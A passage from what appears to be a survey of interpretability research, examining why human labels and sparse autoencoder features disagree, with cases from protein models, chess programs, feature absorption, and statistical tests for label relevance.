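Nguyen took the order from the mathematics of multiplication instead of fitting it to the network. This matters because someone who tried enough reorderings could probably make many networks look tidy. The order also revealed similar patterns for ten different clock sizes. Together, these facts are good evidence that the earlier analysis used the wrong variable. The evidence is weaker than it is for addition, because Nguyen reports no experiments in which removing the four frequencies damaged the network.

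### Gaps and errors in the annotations

A label can also describe the right variable but be missing from some examples that should have it. This is common in biology, where databases record only what someone has already found and entered.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on each of the six layers of one such model, a small version of ESM-2. They compared the latents with 433 kinds of annotation from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database.

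One latent fired on a single amino acid within a short pattern called a Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. A detector score would count the exception as a false alarm, but the surrounding part of the protein closely resembled the labelled examples, and another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix pattern for the same protein. A second latent revealed a protein whose Swiss-Prot entry lacked a label for a type of region called a peptidase S1 domain, and InterPro again confirmed that the protein has one.

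These cases are convincing because InterPro's entries don't depend on the SAE. However, the entries show only that the pattern occurs somewhere in the protein, not that it occurs exactly where the latent fired. Simon and Zou also used a latent to propose unrecorded binding sites in a family of bacterial enzymes, but they have no outside confirmation and say the sites need further validation. We also can't tell from two confirmed gaps what share of all false alarms are really missing labels.

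Missing labels can make a latent's score too high as well as too low. *RumiFold* (2026), which uses Swiss-Prot to label the latents of a protein-folding model, describes its label scores as lower bounds because a missing annotation counts as a negative. This is true of a latent that fires on the unlabelled cases, but not of every latent. Suppose a latent fires on 40 of the 50 labelled members of a protein family and misses ten more members that lack the label. Its measured recall is 40/50 = 0.8, but its true recall is 40/60 ≈ 0.67.

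Simon and Zou's labels were also sometimes too coarse. One latent fired on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It never fired outside such a domain in the test set, so its precision was perfect. But Swiss-Prot labels the whole domain, so the latent's recall was 0.011 and its F1 was about 0.02. Simon and Zou then counted a domain as found if the latent fired anywhere inside it, which raised both scores to 1.

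The latent had been consistent all along, since in all 45 domains it picked out two positions that evolution has kept largely unchanged. Under the new scoring method, however, a latent can get a perfect score without showing where a domain begins and ends. A more lenient method might also produce matches by chance, so Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2, trained new SAEs on the shuffled model and scored them in the same way. None of the new latents matched a biological concept from Swiss-Prot, although hundreds matched particular types of amino acid.

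Even with the lenient score, Swiss-Prot provided labels for fewer than 20% of the latents in the original SAEs. To see whether the others were interpretable, Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe a sample of 1,200 latents and predict from each description how strongly the latent would respond to new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72. How well a latent matched Swiss-Prot was almost unrelated to how well its description predicted its responses. This suggests that many of the unmatched latents follow a pattern, although Claude also had access to Swiss-Prot's written notes on the proteins, so the test was not independent of the database.

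Later work has widened the range of labels. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an SAE for a much larger protein model, in which GPT-5 wrote descriptions of all 16,384 latents. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) examines whether some latents correspond to the local shape of a protein, which a list of functions would not capture.

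Latents can also point to mistakes in text datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), had a language model describe the top latent for each of their classification datasets. If a latent predicts a label well but its description has little to do with the label, the prediction may rely on a coincidence in the data. Latents can also help find annotators' errors. For example, if a latent for ungrammatical text fires on a sentence that annotators marked as correct, the sentence is worth rereading.

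Kantamneni and colleagues found that latents could help detect poor-quality datasets, but that simple methods without SAEs gave similar results. In such cases, the evidence against a label comes from rereading the example. The latent is only useful for choosing which examples to reread, and a sentence chosen this way may turn out to be grammatical.

### Concepts that people lacked

In all of these cases, people could name the right variable once someone had found it. The philosopher Florian Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, considers a harder case, in which a network succeeds because it has picked up real, general features of the data that no human has a concept for. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Researchers use the horse's name for the opposite case,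 in which a network succeeds by exploiting accidental cues.

Schut and colleagues searched for features of this kind in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They describe the work in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Their method looks for a direction v that separates pairs of positions. If r⁺ is the activation for a position in which the concept is present, and r⁻ is the activation for one in which it is absent, v should satisfy

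v · r⁺ ≥ v · r⁻

for as many pairs as possible. The method also favours directions that involve few neurons.

The pairs of positions can come from human labels or from AlphaZero's own choices. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores several ways the game might continue. Schut and colleagues compared positions along the line it chose with positions along a worse line it had also explored. A direction that separates the two sets of positions may capture part of the reason for AlphaZero's plan, even if no player has ever put that reason into words.

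Many of the resulting directions were useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them, first by testing whether another network could learn the concept each one represented. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept only if this version became better at finding the full-strength program's moves in further examples.

Next, they tested whether each concept was novel. They collected AlphaZero's activations for positions from human games and for positions from its own games, and computed the main directions in which each set varied. They counted a concept as novel if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games.

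As a made-up example, suppose each activation consists of three numbers. Human games vary mainly in the first two, and AlphaZero's games vary mainly in the first and third. The closest match to the concept (0.6, 0, 0.8) using the directions from human games is (0.6, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.64. The directions from AlphaZero's games can reconstruct the concept exactly, so it passes.

These concepts had no labels, so labels could not be used to judge them. The main evidence that they are real is that the weaker network learned something useful from them. Schut and colleagues then tested whether chess grandmasters could learn them too. The evidence that people lacked these concepts is less direct. The filter measures what is typical of human games, but a grandmaster may understand an idea that seldom appears on the board. The filter also depends on how AlphaZero represents human games,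 which may differ from how the players thought about them.

### Chess concepts that fade with depth

A study of another chess program also concluded, on weaker evidence, that a network had moved away from human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They used positions that experts had labelled with six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are squares where pawns protect a knight deep in enemy territory. They trained three kinds of probe to detect these concepts at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15.

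In the early layers, the best probes were right about 80–85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, not far above guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers, which produce the strong play, "drift toward alien representations".

Lomasov and colleagues also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that memorised openings are useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions, which the researchers attribute to the model relying on memorised patterns. They describe the drop as 10–20%, but their results table shows drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. The probes had also not been trained on Chess960, so some of the drop may be due to the probes and not the model.

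Probes on the early layers reach 85% accuracy on new positions, so the labels probably have some connection to the activations. But this doesn't show that the early layers represent chess as humans do. Two of the six concepts are pawn advances on one side of the board, and two of the three probes read the activation at the token for the model's chosen move. That token alone may reveal that the move is a pawn advance. Without an untrained model for comparison, it is hard to know how much of the probes' accuracy on the early layers comes from what the model has learned.

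The evidence doesn't rule out any of the other three explanations for the decline. Layer 15 may not contain the right kind of structure, since a network about to produce its output may no longer need to represent an outpost separately. Or the deeper layers may represent the same facts in different terms, as Othello-GPT did. Linear probes for black and white did poorly at every layer of that model, so a researcher who tried only those labels might have called its representation alien too.

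The probes may also have missed concepts that were there. One of the three had access to the activations for every token, while the other two used only one token. With suitable weights, that probe could have exactly reproduced the predictions of the simpler logistic regression probe, yet it scored about 10 to 18 percentage points lower on ordinary chess, so the problem must lie in how it was trained. Chess960 also supplied only 40 positions for each concept, which is few to learn from when each activation has 1,024 numbers.

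Lomasov and colleagues report no experiments that edited the activations. One could take the direction for "knight outpost" from an early layer, where the probes work well, and add it to the activations for a position without an outpost. If the model then rated moves as though the outpost existed, this would be evidence that it uses the concept to choose moves, even if the probes at layer 15 can't detect it.

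## Cases in which the features were at fault

An SAE's features are at fault if independent evidence shows that the SAE missed or distorted something real. Without such evidence, someone could defend any dictionary, even a random one, by saying that its features are correct but unfamiliar. The evidence can come from artificial activations, whose true features the experimenters know, or from changes in a real model's behaviour when researchers alter the direction for a labelled property.

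The best-studied defect is feature absorption. A latent seems to track a general concept but fails to fire on some examples of it, because more specific latents fire instead.

### A latent for S that misses "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, had Gemma-2-2B name the first letters of words. Each prompt contained a few solved examples, such as "tartan" with the answer T, and ended with a new word. The labels are hardly in doubt, and the model does the task well. For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe on the activations at the word, then found the SAE latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. None of the SAEs detected first letters as well as the probes did.

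In one SAE, the latent that best detected words beginning with S had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most of these words but not on "short", where a latent for that particular word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the S direction to the activation as the S latent would have.

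Zhang, Lin and colleagues' idea that such latents track "the letter near the start" can't explain this gap, because "short" also has an S near the start.

To find out what the model was using, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured how much the model's score for S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. After they removed the S probe's direction from the "short" latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore relying on the S direction when it spelled "short", and the SAE had put that direction in a latent that appears to be about one word.

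A general latent can also be missing because narrower latents cover its concept between them. In another SAE, one latent fired on words beginning with a capital L and another on words beginning with a lowercase l. Each had low recall for the label "starts with L", but together they covered it, and both followed a simple rule. Chanin and colleagues call this feature splitting and don't consider it a problem. They detect it by checking whether a classifier's F1 rises by more than 0.03 when it can use one more latent.

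### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Suppose a model has one feature for "starts with S" and another for "short", at right angles and each with a strength of 1. The activation for "snake" is (1, 0) and the activation for "short" is (1, 1). A text contains 25 words that start with S, and five of them are "short". Here are two dictionaries that reconstruct all 25 activations perfectly:

| Dictionary | Directions | Strengths for "snake" | Strengths for "short" | Total strength, 25 words |
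|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 30 |
| Absorbing | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 27.1 |

The absorbing dictionary has the lower penalty, so training favours it even though the separate one matches the true features. The absorbing dictionary's first latent computes x₁ − x₂, which is zero for "short". As a detector of S, that latent has a recall of 20/25 = 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89, while the separate dictionary's S latent scores 1 on both.

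Chanin and colleagues proved that training has no reason to stop halfway. If δ is the amount of the S direction that the second latent has absorbed, from 0 to 1, the average penalty from the two latents is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of inputs with both features and p₁₀ the share with S alone. The penalty falls steadily as δ rises, and the reconstruction stays perfect. Their proof lets the second direction grow longer as it absorbs more. If its length is fixed at one, as is usual, the total strength for "short" is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls all the way from 2 to 1.41.

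They also trained SAEs on artificial activations with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of both. The other two latents were unaffected. The dictionary is at fault here, because the true features are known and the SAE had exactly enough latents for them.

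Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of feature 0 varied, its latent had a strength of 1.00 when the feature occurred alone but only 0.22 when feature 1 was also present. A detector score that counts any strength above zero as "on" would miss this. Absorption also does not require a penalty on strengths. It appeared in an SAE with a fixed number of active latents, since merging two features allows another latent to be active.

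### An efficient code or a distortion?

One could also regard absorption as an efficient way to describe nested concepts. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so when a latent for "short" is active, activating the S latent too adds no information. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as ordinary feature splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". On this view, the S latent correctly detects S words that have no latent of their own, and the label "starts with S" is too broad. The mismatch would then be a case of different structure.

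Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when a related kind of merging is the cheaper code. They call it absorption too, but in their version a shared direction for "fruit" replaces separate directions for apple, banana and pear. Suppose k fruits are present at once, each differing from the shared direction by a part of squared length α², and each active latent costs λ. Separate latents cost λk and make no error. A single shared latent costs λ but leaves an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

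λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With three fruits and α² = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. The formula predicted the change to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings when the researchers compared the two codes directly. Trained SAEs changed close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

The formula also shows a weakness in the case for efficient codes. The researcher chooses λ, and its value doesn't affect the model's computation. If "fruit" replaces "apple" at λ = 0.8 but not at λ = 0.7, the replacement isn't evidence of which one the model uses. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's latent for inputs beginning with "a" supports the same conclusion, since its gaps closed when the SAE could use more latents at once.

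The S latent's encoder needs an exception to keep the latent from firing on "short", and another for every other word whose latent absorbs the S direction. The penalty counts active latents but not these exceptions, so an absorbing dictionary may not be the shorter description once we count them too.

The causal test of the S direction is stronger evidence for distortion. Ablating the "short" latent had an effect only because of its S component, which lies along a direction the probe had learned from S words in general. Someone who saw that the S latent was off would wrongly conclude that the model was not representing the first letter. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) raises a similar concern about splitting. If an SAE has latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation, it may lack the category the model uses.

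However, the test shows only that the model uses the S direction when a prompt asks for a first letter. The model may rarely use it in ordinary text. Causal tests can also fail to distinguish a general concept from a specific one. When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues added a family's shared direction to the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, the model became more likely to name the family's category. Adding the direction for one member of the family had the same median effect.

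The distortion reading seems better supported in the case of "short" for claims about what the model computes with. An absorbing dictionary may still be "correct" in a different sense, as a good way to compress the activations.

Chanin and colleagues measured how common absorption is by looking for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for the letter were off. They counted absorption only if one other latent had by far the largest ablation effect and its direction partly matched the probe's. They found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the letter. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept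 Hierarchies?* that absorption also damages the hierarchies of concepts in SAEs trained on visual data.

### Strong features that hide weaker ones

Makelov and colleagues found a different defect, which they call feature occlusion, in SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small for the indirect-object task. In one part of the model, the activations contained both the recipient's name and the giver's, and ablating either had a similar effect on the model's answer. The SAEs often learned a latent for every recipient but had latents for at most 22 individual givers, out of 216 names.

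Poor settings are an unlikely cause. Makelov and colleagues tried up to 8,192 latents, varied the sparsity penalty a hundredfold and trained on 100,000 prompts, more than there are possible combinations of names and order, but the number of givers never rose above 22.

But a giver counted as found only if some latent had an F1 above 0.5 for that name. A latent shared by four givers would score at most 0.4, so an SAE could fail this test even if it represented the givers in groups.

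A second test avoids this problem because it doesn't require latents to match names. To change the giver in a prompt, an algorithm removed or added up to six latents, choosing those that brought the activation closest to that of a prompt with the new giver. It could choose different latents for each prompt, and nobody had to interpret them. These edits failed in the part of the model where givers were missing, although edits with the labelled directions worked there. An SAE with a good but unfamiliar way of representing givers should have done better.

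Makelov and colleagues suspected that the recipients were hiding the givers, because the directions for recipients were slightly longer. They tested this by shrinking the recipient's part of each activation:

new activation = activation − α × recipient(name)

They then trained SAEs on the new activations. As α rose from 0 to 1, the SAEs found fewer recipients and more givers. The giver labels and the giver's part of the activations stayed the same throughout, so neither can explain why the SAEs had missed the givers before.

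Strength may not be the whole explanation. Makelov and colleagues built artificial activations by adding pairs of random directions with the same difference in average length. SAEs again recovered the stronger features more easily when a match required an F1 of 0.9. At lower cutoffs this advantage shrank and eventually disappeared, whereas in GPT-2 the features for the givers were missing even at 0.5.

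### One property split into many latents

In the same part of GPT-2, the SAEs split a property with only two values, whether the recipient or the giver came first, among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with the same order, the sets hardly overlapped, and Makelov and colleagues could find no clear meaning in any of them. They call this over-splitting.

Researchers varied the random seeds and training prompts to test whether the latents were accidents of training. The resulting latents resembled one another more than they would by chance, so something in the activations was influencing the split.

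They then constructed an artificial case in which the correct answer was two latents. Each activation was a point in 100 dimensions, drawn from one of two round clouds whose centres lay at a distance of 2 on opposite sides of zero. An SAE with 1,000 latents, whose directions they drew at random from the same clouds, had a lower loss than the two correct latents at every sparsity penalty they compared. Large SAEs trained on these data also used many latents.

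Noise is probably the cause. A cloud's centre contributes a squared length of 4 to each activation, but the random scatter around it contributes 100 on average. An SAE can therefore reduce its error more by copying parts of the scatter than by representing the two clouds neatly.

The extra latents are clearly a fault in the artificial data, which contained only the two clouds. It is less clear whether they are a fault in GPT-2, where what looks like scatter may contain features that the labels omit. Makelov and colleagues say that over-splitting doesn't necessarily mean the SAE failed, since a two-valued property may not belong to the best sparse description of the model. Evidence that the model treats these small groups of prompts differently would support that possibility, but they report no experiment that shows this.

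### Too few active latents

An SAE that uses too few latents at a time can also learn wrong directions, because they can give a better reconstruction. Suppose features A and B are at right angles, each with a strength of 1. Half of the inputs contain only A and half contain both, but the SAE may use only one latent per input. A latent that points along A reconstructs the first half perfectly but misses B in the second, for an average squared error of 0.5. A latent that points halfway between A and B reconstructs the second half perfectly and has an error of 0.5 on the first, which lowers the average to 0.25.

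*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE can mix features together when it is allowed too few active latents. The paper used artificial activations made from five features, with two active on average. Feature 0 tended to occur together with each of the others. An SAE that used two latents on average learned all five features perfectly. Another SAE started from that correct solution but could use only 1.8 latents on average. Training moved it away from the solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of feature 0.

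When feature 0 tended *not* to occur with the other features, their latents contained a negative component of it instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect this to be common in language, where most topics rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component for Harry Potter.

A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. SAEs with 11 active latents learned the true features. With 18, many latents were still correct, but with 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At 5 active latents, the trained SAE's reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made of the true features. With only one or two active latents, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much of the variation in the activations as the true features did. Someone who compared dictionaries by their reconstruction at the same sparsity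 would therefore reject the correct one.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) finds that SAEs with too few latents in total also mix correlated features, for the same reason.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in language models that they could measure without labels or known features. If each direction stands for one feature, most directions should be almost at right angles to any activation, because most features are absent from it. Mixed directions overlap with many more activations. In the test with 50 features, this overlap was smallest at the correct number, 11.

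In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active. Sparse probing, which uses labels while the overlap measure does not, gave its best results at about the same point. Because the two measures agree, a low probing score for an SAE with far fewer active latents is probably caused by the dictionary. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. However, the right number may differ between latents. In one SAE with 750 active latents, some seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed.

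### When neither kind of evidence is available

Researchers often have neither known features nor an effect on behaviour to measure. Chanin and colleagues ran into this problem in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B. After about layer 17, the model has already copied the word's first letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating latents at the word changes little. The team believes absorption continues in these layers, but can't show that the model uses the absorbed direction there.

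One proposed test measures how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes to the reconstruction. This can show that the "short" latent contains the S direction in a late layer. But the probe is trained on the labels, so the test can't establish whether the labelled property or the SAE's division is closer to what the model uses.

Another option is to retrain the SAE with different settings. If a gap closes when more latents can be active, the settings are a likely cause. A gap that persists doesn't prove the dictionary correct, since the givers were still missing across a wide range of settings and the over-split latents were similar across random seeds.

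Without stronger evidence, the cause of a mismatch remains unknown, and calling the features "correct but unfamiliar" is as unsupported as calling them wrong. The cause matters less to someone using a latent as a detector, because a latent for deceptive behaviour that stays off in some cases of deception will miss them whether the SAE has distorted the model's features or encoded them efficiently.

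## Two network tests of how labels relate to structure, and their counterparts for features

When human labels don't match an SAE's latents, it helps to rule out explanations one at a time. Peel and colleagues devised two tests that do this for networks. The first checks whether the labels are related to the links, and the second checks whether the labels and the detected communities capture different structure. Interpretability researchers already use something close to the first test, but nobody seems to have built a version of the second for features.

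### Testing whether labels are relevant to a network

The blockmodel entropy significance test doesn't involve detecting communities. Researchers sort the nodes into groups by their labels and fit a stochastic blockmodel, in which the probability of a link depends only on the two nodes' groups. The best estimate of each probability is the number of links divided by the number of pairs of nodes that could have one. Researchers then compute the entropy, the number of bits it takes to record the links for someone who already knows the labels and the probabilities:

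H = Σ N × h(m/N), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The sum covers every group and every pair of groups. For each one, N is the number of possible links, counting each pair of nodes once, and m is the number of actual links. If all the possible links exist, or none do, recording which ones exist takes no bits. If half of them exist, it takes one bit per pair of nodes.

To test whether the labels save more bits than expected by chance, researchers shuffle them among the nodes many times and recompute the entropy each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose entropy is no higher than that of the real labels.

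For example, suppose six people form two triangles of friends, with one more link between the triangles. There are ten ways to divide them into two groups of three:

| Division | Links in one group | Links in the other | Links between groups | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two triangles | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 9 | 4.5 |
| Five other divisions | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 9 | 14.4 |
| Four other divisions | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 | 14.4 |

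If the labels match the triangles, only one division in ten does as well, so the p-value is 1/10. The p-value can't be lower in such a small network, although the labels could hardly fit better. Without labels, the network takes 15.0 bits to describe, so even a wrong division saves about half a bit.

Shuffling keeps the group sizes the same, which matters because smaller groups usually save bits whether or not the grouping is meaningful. If all six people had different labels, recording the links would take no bits, but this would also be true after any shuffle, so the p-value would be 1.

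### Lawyers and malaria genes

Peel and colleagues applied the test to three networks among the lawyers at one firm, based on friendship, working together and asking for advice. They had five attributes for each lawyer, including status (partner or associate) and type of practice. The p-values under the plain blockmodel were:

| Network | Status | Gender | Office | Practice | Law school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
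| Friendship | < 10⁻⁶ | 0.034 | < 10⁻⁶ | 0.033 | 0.134 |
| Working together | < 10⁻³ | 0.094 | < 10⁻⁶ | < 10⁻⁶ | 0.922 |
| Advice | < 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 | < 10⁻⁶ | < 10⁻⁶ | 0.205 |

Several attributes are relevant to each network, so calling any one of them the ground truth would be arbitrary. Peel and colleagues conclude that all five are relevant, but the evidence for law school is weak. Its p-value fell below 0.05 under only one of the four versions of the blockmodel they tried, where it was 0.014 for friendship and 0.046 for advice.

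The choice of model also affects the results for other attributes. In the advice network, gender has a p-value of 0.010 under the plain model but 0.205 under a degree-corrected one. This could happen if men and women differed mainly in how many links they had. A high p-value therefore means that the labels are irrelevant to the kind of structure the model can describe, but they might be relevant under another model.

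The malaria example is a clearer case of irrelevant labels. Its nine networks link similar genes of the malaria parasite, and each gene is labelled by the parasite genome it came from. Eight of the nine p-values were above 0.05, and the other was 0.020. Peel and colleagues treat all nine as non-significant, which seems reasonable because nine independent tests of irrelevant labels would produce at least one value this low about 17% of the time. The network with the low value had a p-value of 0.388 under a degree-corrected model.

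These networks do have structure, since another classification of the same genes had p-values below 10⁻⁵ in all nine. Nothing suggests that the genome labels are wrong, either. They record where each gene came from, which has little to do with what other genes it resembles.

### Why a low p-value doesn't mean a strong relationship

A p-value depends on both the amount of data and the strength of the relationship. In artificial networks of 1,000 nodes, Peel and colleagues could detect that labels were relevant even when the communities were too weak for any algorithm to find from the links alone. A researcher might therefore get a very low p-value for labels that no community detection method could be expected to recover.

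Mangold and Roth (2023), in *Quantifying metadata relevance to network block structure using description length*, point out another problem. Once the real labels beat every shuffle, the p-value can't fall any further. In their artificial network, labels that were right for about 85% of the nodes got the same p-value as labels that were nearly perfect. They propose a measure of strength instead:

γ = (labels − best) / (shuffled − best)

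Each term is a description length. "Best" refers to the best division an algorithm can find. "Shuffled" is a cutoff that only 1% of shuffled labels beat. If the best division needs 500 bits, the labels 560 and the cutoff 700, then γ = 60/200 = 0.3. A value of 0 means the labels do as well as the best division, and a value of 1 or more means they are no better than the cutoff.

For the lawyers, Mangold and Roth found that office was highly relevant to all three networks. Status mattered most for friendship, and practice mattered most for advice. Gender and law school were essentially irrelevant in all three, even though gender had a p-value of 0.010 in one of them. γ also depends on how strong the network's communities are, so two sets of labels that match their communities equally well can get different values. This is a limitation, though Mangold and Roth consider it desirable.

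### Testing labels against activations

To adapt the test to a language model, we have to compare the labels with the activations, not the latents. A shuffle test on the latents would only test whether the labels match them, which the label-based score already measures. We couldn't tell from it whether a poor match was due to the labels or the SAE.

The simplest version predicts each activation from the average of its labelled group. Suppose three French sentences have activations of 4, 5 and 6, and three English ones have 0, 1 and 2. The squared distances from the two group averages add up to 4. Among the nine other ways to divide the sentences into two equal groups, the lowest total is 17.3, so the p-value is again 1/10.

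With real activations, researchers more often train a probe on the labels, test it on new inputs, and repeat this with shuffled labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for small networks that track properties of a sequence, such as whether it has contained an odd or even number of ones. With shuffled labels, the average accuracy on this task stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, no better than guessing. With the real labels, it was at least 0.9997. Ten shuffles can't produce a very low p-value, but the gap is large enough to be convincing without one.

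The result of a shuffle test depends on what the shuffle preserves. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to tell which of a model's internal states lead to success on a question. The success rate varies with a state's position, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still did better with the real labels. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the advantage averaged about 0.28 in the language model Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

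If labels fail such a test, they may have been scrambled, they may describe something the model doesn't represent, or the probe may be too simple. For example, linear probes for black and white discs did little better on Othello-GPT than on an untrained network, although the labels were accurate and a nonlinear probe could recover them.

Passing the test is weaker evidence for features than for networks. An activation is computed from the text, so it will contain some information about almost any label a reader could assign from that text. A label can pass because the activation indicates which word the model is processing, even if the model doesn't use the labelled property.

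### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be a preposition and "ran" always an adjective. These tags have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones:

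| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large nonlinear one can also learn nearly arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer helped, but dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't help consistently.

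Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). On a version of the network with untrained upper layers, the probe's selectivity was only 20.6, so it probably relied more on word identity there. Its accuracy was still 96.3%, so accuracy alone would suggest that training added almost nothing to the second layer.

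*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that the random tags in control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal probe for the task only memorises.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the random tags. Accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Success on the task therefore depends both on the probe and on how easily it can identify words from the activations, which makes low selectivity hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues likewise write that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether a probe has used the property in question or something else.

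If a simple probe does well on the real labels and much worse on the control, a mismatch between the labels and the latents is unlikely to come from irrelevant labels. The probe may have found a property that the SAE missed or represents differently.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Researchers can also keep the labels and randomise part of the dictionary, which tests whether a high score requires a good dictionary. Klotz and colleagues did a simple version of this by subtracting an untrained SAE's score. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while holding some of their parts at or near random values.

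The first experiment tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations. Each activation was a vector of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 features drawn from a set of 3,200 with random directions. The SAEs had the right number of latents and the right target for how many should be active. When all features were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent.

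In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common.

In the version with equally common features, these are clear cases of the method failing, because the features were known and TopK's success shows that an SAE could find them. It is less clear how far the result applies to real models. The artificial activations had one active feature for every five dimensions, while the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had one active latent for every 7 to 29, though nobody knows how many features the model itself uses at once. The artificial features also occurred independently. Korznikov and colleagues argue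 that correlations would only make the task harder, and TopK again did best in their test on SynthSAEBench, which includes correlated features.

They then turned to real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines. In the first, the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder still learns when each latent should fire. In the second, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights are random, so training can adjust only the latents' thresholds and directions. The table gives the results for BatchTopK in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents:

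| SAE | Variation explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Nearly fixed directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

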